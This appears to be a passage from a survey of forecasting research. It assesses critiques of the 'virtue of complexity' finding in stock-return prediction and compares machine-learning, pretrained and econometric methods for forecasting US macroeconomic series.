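In *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, Nagel (2025) examined the most striking case, a model with 12,000 features fitted to 12 months of returns with almost no penalty. His argument has four steps.

First, the forecast is a weighted sum of past outcomes, as in any ridgeless regression. Here the outcomes are the last 12 returns, and months whose features resemble today's get more weight.

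Second, with thousands of random Fourier features, the similarity of two months has a simple form. It is approximately

exp(−2 × D)

where D is the sum of the squared differences between the 15 original predictors in the two months. A forecaster could therefore skip the features and work with a 12 by 12 table of similarities. Nagel did this, with a small adjustment for the way the original study rescaled its features, and his forecasts had a correlation of 0.93 with those from the 12,000 features.

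Third, most of the predictors are persistent, so the most similar months are usually the most recent ones. Suppose each predictor typically drifts by 0.1 standard deviations a month. The current month's similarity is then about 0.74 to the previous month, 0.17 to six months ago and 0.03 to 12 months ago. The regression adjusts for how similar the past months are to one another, but on average the weights still fall with age. This makes the strategy a form of momentum, or buying after recent gains.

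Fourth, all the similarities fall when the predictors are volatile. If the monthly drift is 0.2 standard deviations instead of 0.1, the similarity to the previous month falls from 0.74 to 0.30. The strategy therefore takes smaller positions in volatile periods. The original study found that the strategy reduced its investment before recessions and interpreted this as something the model had learned. Nagel attributes the reduction to the volatility of the predictors.

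The weights on past returns depend only on the predictors, as they do in ordinary least squares, so this alone proves little. The difference is the length of the window. A regression on decades of data could average the returns that followed months long ago when share prices were similarly high relative to dividends, but a 12-month window leaves little to average except the returns after the latest few months.

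If Nagel is right, a simple rule should do about as well. His rule is

forecast = (0.05/s²) × (12 × latest return + 11 × the one before + … + 1 × the oldest)/78

where s² is the average variance of the 15 predictors over the 12 months. The rule earned an information ratio of 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the 12,000 features. (The second figure is lower than the original 0.30 because Nagel did not divide returns by their recent volatility, which can create slight artificial predictability.) After he allowed for the returns of the simple rule, the information ratio of the complex model fell to 0.10, with a t-statistic of 0.9. Nearly all the gains of both strategies came before the 1970s.

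### Two experiments with altered data

Nagel then tested whether the model's forecasts would adjust if momentum stopped working. He added an artificial series to the market's returns, constructed so that gains tended to reverse within two months. In a second experiment, he kept the true returns but altered the predictors, flipping the sign of each monthly shock at random. This removes most of the information in the predictors but preserves their persistence and the timing of their volatile periods.

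| Data | Information ratio, 12,000 features | Information ratio, simple rule | 12,000 features, after allowing for the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Returns that reverse | −0.19 | −0.43 | −0.07 |
| Predictors with random signs | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.09 |

The complex model kept buying after gains when that lost money, and it did almost as well with scrambled predictors as with real ones.

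The reversal experiment was a hard test because no method could have reliably detected the reversals in 12 months of returns. The artificial series was about twice as volatile as the market, and its reversals correspond to a correlation of roughly −0.1 to −0.15 between returns one or two months apart. An estimate of that correlation from 12 months of data has a standard error of about 0.29. Momentum in the actual returns is also weak, so the model could not have detected that in 12 months either. It must have tended to buy after gains regardless of the data. A method without that tendency would have earned roughly nothing on the artificial returns, rather than losing money.

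### The most that 12 months could teach

Nagel also calculated how well the strategy could do if the researchers had the right model. He assumed that P independent, equally important features truly drive returns, that the regression includes all of them, and that someone who knew the coefficients could earn a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38, or 1.3 a year. This roughly matches the original study's own calibration. His formula gives these annual Sharpe ratios for a ridgeless regression on 12 months:

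| Features | Realistic noise | No noise at all |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.17 | 1.02 |
| 1,200 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| 12,000 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The study's gains were largest with thousands of features, where the formula allows almost no gain. With 12 months and 12,000 features, ridgeless regression is so biased that it misses most of the true relationship even without noise. Persistent predictors make this worse because they barely move within a year. According to Nagel, Hasan Fallahgoul reached a similar conclusion in 2025 using bounds from information theory.

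### Adding an intercept

The original regression had no intercept, so it forecast zero when all the features were zero. Guo and colleagues added one and ran the 12,000-feature model on the same data. With an intercept, a heavy penalty pulls the forecast towards the average of the last 12 returns instead of zero.

| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | 1931–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
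| Average of the last 12 months | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 12,000 features, no penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 12,000 features, penalty chosen by validation | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

The out-of-sample R² relative to the 12-month average was between zero and −0.02 in every period. That average is a weak benchmark for squared error, because if returns were independent, its error would be about 8% above that of a long-run mean. The unpenalized model earned more than its exposure to the market explained, with a t-statistic of 3.18 over the full period, but the t-statistic fell to 1.46 once the researchers allowed for the returns from timing the market with the 12-month average. After 1975, neither the 12-month average nor any version of the model beat the market.

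Elmore and Strauss (2025) found the same link. With a large penalty, forecasts from 12-month windows had a 97.5% correlation with the average return over the past 12 months, and adding features did not produce high Sharpe ratios or profitable strategies.

Guo and colleagues also chose the penalty by validation, which led to the largest available value in 47.68% of months. They take this as evidence that the features are useless, but it is weak evidence. They fitted the model to 11 months and checked it on the twelfth, so each choice depended on a single return. As the penalty falls, the forecast moves away from the average in one direction. If the return is on the opposite side of the average from the forecast, the largest penalty gives the smallest error. This would happen about half the time with useless features, and only a little less often with slightly useful ones.

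Their randomization test is more informative. For each forecast, they kept the returns but replaced the features with those from a different, randomly chosen period of the same length. In 100 runs with mismatched features, the Sharpe ratio was nearly always between 0.42 and 0.44. The real features gave 0.43, at the 33rd percentile of those runs. The t-statistic for returns beyond the 12-month average was lower with the real features than in 97% of the mismatched runs.

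### Was leaving out the intercept a mistake?

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, revised in November 2025, Kelly and Malamud (2025) argue that the criticisms have little bearing on the original study's theory or findings. (Kelly also works for AQR, an investment firm.) 양 summarizes how the paper's first version answered three of the critics.

Kelly and Malamud argue that leaving out the intercept kept the model from simply learning momentum, a well-known effect. Models with an intercept are in fact highly correlated with momentum strategies. According to Guo and colleagues, Kelly and Malamud's reply also says that the average monthly return, 0.007, is close to zero. Guo and colleagues object that the regressions used returns divided by their recent volatility, and these scaled returns average 0.16, with a t-statistic of 5.

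Both figures imply a mean of about 0.15 standard deviations. Assuming a mean of zero therefore adds about 2% to the squared error, while estimating the mean from 12 months adds about 8%. So Kelly and Malamud had a good reason to omit the intercept with such a short window, although the t-statistic of 5 shows that a mean estimated over decades would have been better than either approach.

But leaving out the intercept did not remove momentum, because many of the features hardly change over 12 months, and a feature that hardly changes works like an intercept. Guo and colleagues repeated the no-intercept regressions after subtracting each feature's average over the window, which removes this effect. The Sharpe ratio fell from 0.40 to 0.18 without a penalty, and from 0.46 to 0.12 with the penalty that had done best in the original study.

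Their explanation, that the model just tracks the 12-month average, fits the no-intercept version less well. Without a penalty, that version's returns had a correlation of only 0.38 with those of the 12-month average, and its t-statistic after allowing for that average was 1.88, just short of the usual 5% threshold. Nagel's rule, which also uses the volatility of the predictors, explains more of the original result.

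### Is an average of simple models a complex model?

In 2023 Jonathan Berk objected that the published Sharpe ratios were averages over 1,000 sets of random weights, so no investor could have earned them. Daniel Buncic followed this up in 2025 by averaging the 1,000 forecasts first and then calculating one Sharpe ratio for the resulting strategy. When he also included an intercept, the advantage of the larger models disappeared.

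Kelly and Malamud reply that an average of many simple models is itself a complex model. They are right, because if each of 1,000 regressions uses its own 12 features, the average forecast is a linear function of 12,000 features. They also say that Buncic's simple models have high Sharpe ratios but much lower information ratios, so these models would add less to a portfolio that already holds the market.

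The reply also weakens the original claim. A forecaster can get the benefit by averaging many small regressions, so the number of parameters in any one model no longer matters much. But Buncic's criticism mainly affects the small models. Nagel finds that the order of averaging makes little difference with 12,000 features, so that order cannot explain the largest model's performance.

### Noisy predictors and fake ones

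Álvaro Cartea, Qi Jin and Yuantao Shi showed in 2025 that if the predictors contain measurement error, the Sharpe ratio can fall as the model grows. They confirmed this by adding noise to the real predictors. Kelly and Malamud answer that this is a special case of their own theory, that enough noise will ruin any model, and that in the real data the Sharpe ratio rises as the model grows. The first two points seem fair. The third answers the criticism only if that rise comes from learning, which is the point in dispute.

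To counter Nagel, they ran their own experiment with fake predictors that had the same persistence and correlations as the real ones but no connection to returns. The model's performance disappeared. They argue that the fake predictors should have worked as well if the model were only a mechanical form of momentum. Nagel responds that their fake predictors had constant volatility, so the model could no longer take smaller positions in turbulent periods. When he used fake predictors that kept the changes in volatility, the performance remained.

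The two experiments suggest that the useful part of the predictors is the timing of their volatility. Part of Kelly and Malamud's case may still hold, since that timing may be a real signal about future returns, and Nagel accepts that his method cannot remove it. But the regression did not learn this signal from the 12 returns, because it would have reduced its positions in volatile periods even if doing so had always lost money.

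They also call Nagel's rule a distillation, meaning a simple model that someone builds to imitate a complex one after seeing how it behaves. On this view, the credit for finding the strategy belongs to the complex model. Guo and colleagues respond that the 12-month average is a standard benchmark that needs no such hindsight, though it matches the original model less closely than Nagel's rule does. The objection would matter more if the question were which model found the strategy first, but it does not explain how 12 returns could have revealed the strategy.

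### Nominal and effective complexity

In their reply, Kelly and Malamud distinguish nominal complexity from effective complexity, much as earlier sections distinguished the number of parameters from the effective degrees of freedom. This distinction may answer Nagel's calculation, which treats all 12,000 features as independent and equally important. The features actually overlap heavily, because they all come from the same 15 predictors. If returns depended mainly on a few directions in which the features vary a lot, a model could learn more from 12 months of returns than the table above indicates.

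But this defence implies that the figure of 12,000 parameters overstates the model's complexity. In the version by Guo and colleagues with a validated penalty, the median effective degrees of freedom were 2.49, including one for the intercept, so the model was closer to a regression with one or two predictors than to one with thousands. Its success or failure is therefore weak evidence about whether very complex models forecast returns better than simple ones.

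### Limits to learning

The reply also stresses the limits to learning. A model that has to estimate many coefficients from little data can forecast badly even if returns are quite predictable, so a low out-of-sample R² does not show that there is nothing to predict. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, turn this into a lower bound on true predictability. Bryzgalova (2026), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, a conference discussion of the paper, states it as

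true R² ≥ (out-of-sample R² + L)/(1 + L)

where L measures how much the method overfits.

Least squares under the earlier ideal conditions shows where the formula comes from. In that case, overfitting multiplies the unavoidable error by 1 + L, where L = N/(T − N − 1), and the bound holds exactly. With five predictors and 60 quarters, L is 0.093, so an out-of-sample R² of zero means that the predictors truly explain about 8% of the variance, which matches the break-even figure in the earlier table.

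The argument is sound, and it is a good reason not to conclude from Guo and colleagues' results that stock returns are unpredictable, a conclusion they do not draw themselves. But the bound concerns what a forecaster could achieve if she knew the true relationship. A large gap between the bound and the measured R² means that the model failed to learn most of that relationship, which is Nagel's point about 12-month windows. The bound is also only as reliable as the measured R². If nothing is predictable, the out-of-sample R² should be about −L, so the evidence for predictability is how far the measured value is above −L, and chance alone can produce such a difference.

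### Longer windows and other markets

If the model were learning, more data should help, but in the original study the 12-month window did better than longer ones. Nagel finds that with 60 and 120 months the model still behaves like volatility-timed momentum. In the one exception to Guo and colleagues' negative results, the model with a 120-month window and a low penalty earned significantly more than a benchmark based on the average return over the same window could explain. The result did not hold in either half of the period. With a validated penalty, the t-statistic was 1.90, and mismatched features did better about a quarter of the time.

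Kelly and Malamud's new evidence includes the gain from combining many models, which they call the virtue of ensemble complexity. Kelly's slides also cite earlier work in which Sharpe ratios rose with complexity for international stocks, bonds, commodities, currencies and interest rates. These results make it less likely that the original finding was a fluke of one market. Nagel's explanation could still hold, because a built-in momentum strategy would earn money in any market where prices trend, and some of these tests used past returns as the predictors.

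The evidence is stronger for models that choose among individual stocks, where each month provides thousands of returns instead of one, which reduces the noise. Antoine Didisheim and colleagues, including Kelly and Malamud, applied random Fourier features to 130 characteristics of US companies and got substantially higher Sharpe ratios with 360 months of training data than with 12. Nagel accepts this as a sign that the model captured real patterns. He notes that with 12 months the model may again be mostly following momentum, since the closest match to a company's current characteristics is usually the same company a month earlier.

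## Which methods have forecast best on real economic data?

The comparison on 12 months of stock returns covered one target and one family of models, but forecasters usually choose from a wider range of methods. Error ratios from separate papers are a poor guide to that choice because the targets, test periods and benchmarks differ. The useful evidence comes from studies that run many methods on the same data.

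### Two contests from before the pandemic

In a 2021 paper, Marcelo Medeiros and colleagues used a large set of monthly predictors to compare machine-learning methods with standard benchmarks for forecasting US inflation. The random forest forecast most accurately, which they attributed to how it selects variables and to nonlinear links between inflation and past values of other series.

A forest differs from a factor regression in several ways at once, so its victory does not show which difference mattered. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, whose study appeared in a journal in 2022, tried to separate them. They started from an autoregression and from an autoregression with factors, and then changed one feature at a time. They did this for five US monthly series and five horizons, over almost 40 years of forecasts. Each comparison involved models that differed only in the feature under study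 and that forecast the same target for the same month. The results were:

- Nonlinearity, from random forests or kernel ridge regression, helped most. It improved forecasts of all five series, especially at long horizons.
- Ridge, the lasso and the elastic net did not improve on the factor model as ways of handling many predictors.
- K-fold cross-validation and BIC, a relative of AIC with a heavier penalty, chose settings best on average.
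- A loss function that ignores small errors, which support vector regression uses, made forecasts worse.

The nonlinear models used past values of the target and a few principal components rather than the raw predictor series, an approach that combines the first two findings. Their gains were largest when economic uncertainty was high, when credit was tight and when housing bubbles burst.

The result for factors seems to conflict with Boot and Keijsers, who found that ridge forecast most FRED-MD series better than components did. The choice of targets may explain this, since five major indicators probably follow the business cycle more closely than a typical FRED-MD series does, and components capture the business cycle well.

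### Letting boosting choose between a tree and a line

Because trees handle straight lines poorly in short samples, a forest with hundreds of predictors can lose to an autoregression with four lags. Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *LGB+*, adds straight lines to gradient boosting. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a random subsample of quarters and fit the usual small tree to the remaining errors.
2. Take a random subset of predictors, find the one most correlated with the errors, and fit a regression on it alone.
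3. Add a fraction of each candidate to the forecast, and keep whichever does better on the quarters left out of the subsample.

The competition in step 3 is noisy when the data series are short, because few quarters are left to judge it. A second version skips the competition and makes one linear correction after every 5 to 20 trees. Bradley Efron and colleagues showed in 2004 that linear steps like these, used without trees, approximately reproduce the lasso's solutions.

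In simulations with 250 observations and six predictors, least squares did best when the relationship was linear and worst when it was nonlinear, while LGB+ came close to the best method in both cases. The predictors explained a third of the outcome's variance, so the best possible R² was 0.33. With a linear relationship, least squares reached 0.32, LGB+ 0.27, a random forest 0.25 and ordinary boosting 0.22. With a relationship made of a sine wave and a logarithm, the random forest reached 0.11, LGB+ 0.10, ordinary boosting 0.04 and least squares 0.00.

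### Ten methods on 1,700 columns

Goulet Coulombe then forecast six quarterly US series one, two and four quarters ahead. The predictors were the FRED-QD series, each with four lags and three moving averages, plus four principal components with their lags. This makes about 1,700 predictors, with at most 184 quarters of training data for the first forecast. The benchmark was an autoregression with four lags, or AR(4).

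The tests compared LGB+ and its alternating version with eight alternatives, including TabPFN and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The first test period covers the 51 quarters from 2007 to 2019. The second starts in 2021 or 2022, depending on the series, and ends in early 2025, so it has only 17 or 13 quarters.

The survey covers five of the six targets: GDP growth, unemployment, inflation, industrial production and housing starts. With three horizons each, that gives 15 comparisons per period. Here is how many times each method had a lower MSFE than the AR(4):

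| Method | 2007–2019 | After the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 12 | 4 |
| Neural network | 11 | 2 |
| Ridge regression | 9 | 9 |
| Professional forecasters | 8 | 8 |
| LGB+ | 8 | 5 |
| LGB+, alternating version | 8 | 2 |
| TabPFN | 8 | 4 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 6 | 8 |
| Ordinary boosting | 6 | 3 |
| Factor-augmented autoregression | 3 | 1 |

The comparisons overlap because they all include the same recession, and one method may beat another by only a tiny margin. Even so, a forecaster who had chosen the random forest or the neural network for its record up to 2019 would have done badly afterwards. Ridge regression did better, although after 2021 its squared error for inflation one quarter ahead was twice the benchmark's.

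The factor model's poor performance does not fit well with the 2022 study's findings. The model here always used four components and two lags of each, whereas the earlier study included the choice of settings in its comparison. This may explain some of the difference, but Goulet Coulombe does not test it.

LGB+ had its best result for unemployment one quarter ahead in the first period, with an MSFE ratio of 0.45, compared with 0.73 for the forest and 0.74 for ordinary boosting. Shuffling one predictor's values at a time and measuring the rise in error showed that past unemployment mattered most. New claims for unemployment benefits also contributed, through the linear steps. People file claims before they appear in the unemployment rate, so the relationship is almost an accounting one. Building permits, which come before housing starts, played the same role for housing.

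After the pandemic these links became less reliable. Building permits made the housing forecasts worse. Output of nondurable materials, which used to fall sharply before recessions, wrongly signaled a recession after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 2022. For unemployment one quarter ahead, the MSFE ratio relative to the autoregression was 1.94 for LGB+, 2.27 for ordinary boosting, and 1.31 for the professionals, so all three were less accurate than the autoregression. The professionals were the only forecasters who did not predict that recession.

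The comparison with professional forecasters is inexact. Goulet Coulombe shifted 37 slowly published series by a quarter to allow for their delays, but he does not describe correcting for later revisions. The professionals had only first estimates, though they could also use news and judgment that are not in the dataset.

### Gains that arrive steadily

Two methods with the same average error can fail in very different ways. In a companion study, Goulet Coulombe measures this with ratios from finance. He treats the reduction in squared error each quarter as a return. The Sortino ratio divides the average return by the typical size of the losses, calculated as

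√(average of the squared negative returns, counting positive ones as zero)

so large gains in good quarters do not count against a method.

For unemployment four quarters ahead, from 2007 to 2019, the random forest cut the MSFE by 20% and the neural network by 18%. The random forest's Sortino ratio was 4.8 and the neural network's was 0.5, so the neural network had much worse quarters. For GDP growth one quarter ahead, the neural network had a slightly larger average gain than professional forecasters (21% against 19%) but a lower Sortino ratio (1.09 against 1.80). Kernel ridge regression did better than either on both measures, with a gain of 29% and a ratio of 2.85.

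He also uses a measure called the Edge Ratio to test whether a method ever offers something that its rivals do not. It adds up the method's winning margins in the quarters when it was the most accurate, divides by its total shortfall in the other quarters, and multiplies by the number of rivals. Equally informative methods would each score about 1. For GDP growth one quarter ahead, the factor model scored 0.85 and the professionals 0.08, even though the factor model did not beat the autoregression on average. The factor model was occasionally right when the other methods were not, which is a reason to include it in an average of forecasts but not to rely on it alone.

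These ratios depend heavily on a few bad quarters, and the first period contains one deep recession. The study concludes that it is often feasible to beat the professionals on average error but much harder to match their reliability.

### Who foresaw the inflation of 2021?

US consumer prices rose at an average annualized rate of 6.93% in 2021. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) examines what each method would have predicted from the data available in December 2020. The benchmark is an ARMA(1,1), an autoregression that also uses its latest forecast error. The machine-learning models' inputs were about 128 monthly series with four lags each, plus eight principal components.

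| Method | Forecast for 2021 |
|---|---|
| ARMA, estimated on 1960–2020 | 3.52% |
| Model that switches between two inflation regimes | 3.29% |
| Average of ridge, lasso, elastic net, random forest and neural network | 3.00% |
| Autoregression with drifting coefficients | 1.73% |
| ARMA, estimated on 1973–1980 only | 6.19% |
| ARMA, weighted towards months with similar oil-price growth | 7.82% |
| ARMA on 1960–2020, plus the errors it would have made in 1978–79 | 6.83% |

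None of the data-rich methods came close, and their average was below the forecast of the three-parameter model. The long-run level of inflation in each ARMA shows why. Forecasts from such a model drift towards

intercept / (1 − persistence)

which is 0.49/(1 − 0.86) = 3.5% for the full sample and 0.83/(1 − 0.90) = 8.3% for 1973 to 1980. Most rows since 1960 come from decades of low, stable inflation, and every method that weights the rows equally learns mainly from those. Extra columns do not help if the relevant rows are scarce.

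The successful forecasts required someone to decide that 2021 would resemble the 1970s. Stevanović argues that the signs were visible at the time, since a measure of supply-chain pressure was four standard deviations above its mean and oil prices were recovering fast. He reports making such a forecast himself in May 2021. Of the 56 windows he tried, 34 gave forecasts between 5.5% and 8.5%, so the result does not depend on one choice of dates. The same approach forecast the 1979 surge to within half a percentage point.

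Still, he chose the 1970s knowing that inflation had surged then, and testing on two surges cannot show how often the same signals would have raised a false alarm. The forecasts also matched the year's average much better than its monthly path.

Professionals who could revise their views during 2021 did little better. The Survey of Professional Forecasters averaged 3.89% over its four rounds that year.

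### Borrowing observations from elsewhere

A forecaster with only 60 quarters of data can use a model that has already learned from other data. The 2018 M4 competition, which covered 100,000 series from many fields, gave an early sign that this could work. The winner was a neural network hybrid by Slawek Smyl. Goulet Coulombe calculates that it improved on a simple benchmark by an average of 11.6% across the 48,000 monthly series, compared with 7.0% for a standard ARIMA model, which extends the ARMA to trending series.

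TabPFN's developers trained it on millions of artificial tables, each with predictors and an outcome, until it could predict missing outcomes in a new table. A forecaster gives it data from past quarters and the latest values of the predictors, and it returns a forecast in a single pass, without estimating any coefficients on her data. What it learned from the artificial tables serves as a prior, like the assumption in ridge regression that coefficients are small. Whether this prior improves or worsens the forecast depends on how closely the economy resembles the artificial tables.

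In the LGB+ study, TabPFN had the lowest error for unemployment four quarters ahead before the pandemic, with an MSFE ratio of 0.52. It also did best for GDP growth at that horizon, both before and after the pandemic. But for industrial production two quarters ahead, its ratio after the pandemic was 3.44.

*MACROCAST*, which learned from artificial series and simulations based on each vintage, offers a broader test on monthly data. Its authors forecast 123 FRED-MD series from August 1999 to December 2024, leaving out targets in the first half of 2020. They scored the forecasts against figures published about six months after each target date. Its rivals included two other pretrained models, Chronos-2 and Moirai2, and two econometric ones. One was a factor model. The other was a Bayesian vector autoregression, which forecasts all the series from each other's past values and shrinks the coefficients.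 These are the median MSFE ratios against an AR(1), with the published ratios squared:

| Method | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACROCAST | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Moirai2 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Factor model | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.06 |

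MACROCAST improved on the AR(1) for 86% of the series one month ahead and for about 75% a year ahead. The typical gain was only 6% at one month and almost zero at twelve. One month ahead, more than half of the gains were significant at the 10% level, which was not true of any rival. MACROCAST was also rarely much worse than the AR(1), whereas the econometric models had root mean squared errors more than 10% above the AR(1)'s for about a quarter of the series a year ahead.

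The averages hide large differences between series. For total employment one month ahead, MACROCAST had a ratio of 0.56, against 0.72 for Chronos-2 and 0.73 for the Bayesian model, and its gains were still significant a year ahead. For the unemployment rate one month ahead, MACROCAST did worse, with a ratio of 0.92 against about 0.66 for both Chronos-2 and the Bayesian model. Chronos-2's training data may have included some of the test data, but MACROCAST's cannot have.

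Adapting a pretrained model to a short sample can bring overfitting back. *MACROCAST* describes a 2026 study by Guerron-Quintana and colleagues in which Chronos-2, a pretrained model with 120 million parameters, beat Bayesian vector autoregressions on average, mostly in crises. Further training on US macroeconomic data made its forecasts less accurate for most series and horizons, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. The MACROCAST model has only one million parameters and learns from simulated series instead.

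Pretrained models have done less well on stock returns. Rahimikia and colleagues tested them on daily returns from 94 countries and regions, a panel with plenty of observations but very little signal. Their US results compare Chronos with CatBoost, a version of boosted trees, when each sees the past 512 trading days:

| Model | Out-of-sample R² | Annual Sharpe ratio before costs |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.03% | 6.39 |
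| Chronos as released | −1.37% | 2.92 |
| Chronos, further trained on financial data | −1.89% | at most 0.07 |
| Chronos, trained from scratch on financial data | below CatBoost's | 5.42 |

Pretraining on other kinds of series helped little, and training on returns from the start closed most of the gap. Another model, TimesFM, reached a Sharpe ratio of 7.62, above CatBoost's, after training on global returns and company characteristics. But these portfolios trade every day, and with trading costs of 0.4%, every model in the cost comparison lost money.

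### Why the winner keeps changing

The table lists the method with the lowest MSFE in the LGB+ study, its ratio to the AR(4), and its Diebold–Mariano statistic in brackets:

| Target and horizon | 2007–2019 | After the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 1 quarter | Kernel ridge, 0.71 (1.41) | Ridge, 0.89 (0.48) |
| GDP growth, 4 quarters | TabPFN, 0.84 (1.22) | TabPFN, 0.28 (1.03) |
| Unemployment, 1 quarter | LGB+, 0.45 (1.86) | TabPFN, 0.74 (0.66) |
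| Unemployment, 4 quarters | TabPFN, 0.52 (1.72) | Professionals, 0.24 (1.28) |
| Inflation, 1 quarter | Professionals, 0.75 (1.38) | Kernel ridge, 0.88 (0.62) |
| Inflation, 4 quarters | Professionals, 0.64 (1.91) | Kernel ridge, 0.58 (1.79) |
| Industrial production, 1 quarter | Alternating LGB+, 0.77 (1.61) | Professionals, 0.79 (0.99) |
| Housing starts, 1 quarter | LGB+, 0.94 (0.36) | Alternating LGB+, 0.69 (1.02) |

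Luck explains part of the turnover. The best of ten methods with independent gains would need a statistic of about 2.57 to be significant at the 5% level, and no winner in the table reaches that. The shared benchmark lowers the threshold somewhat, but most of the winners would still miss it. Some smaller, steadier gains do pass. For unemployment four quarters ahead before the pandemic, the professional forecasters cut the MSFE by 16% with a statistic of 3.58, and the random forest cut it by 20% with a statistic of 2.83.

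Recessions strongly affect which method forecasts best. Before the pandemic, much of the possible gain in accuracy came from 2008 and 2009, when unemployment rose steeply and flexible models could exploit the signs of it. This is consistent with the finding that nonlinearity helps most in uncertain times. From 2022 to 2025, unemployment barely moved, and methods that reacted strongly to signs of a recession lost accuracy by raising false alarms.

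The forecast horizon also changes which information is useful. One quarter ahead, most of the useful information comes from a few near-mechanical relationships and the target's own past, which suits linear steps. Goulet Coulombe finds that in his unemployment forecasts, past unemployment matters less at longer horizons, while bank lending conditions and other financial indicators matter more. The professionals and TabPFN do better at those horizons.

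Benchmarks change too, even when their formula stays the same. An AR(4) for inflation estimated on data from the 1960s onward includes the high inflation of the 1970s, so it forecast persistent inflation once the 2021 surge was under way. Goulet Coulombe notes that this made it unusually hard to beat. One quarter ahead, the professionals' ratio rose from 0.75 before the pandemic to 2.54 after it. Stevanović's ARMA used a similar sample but failed because it had to forecast all of 2021 from December 2020, before the surge began.
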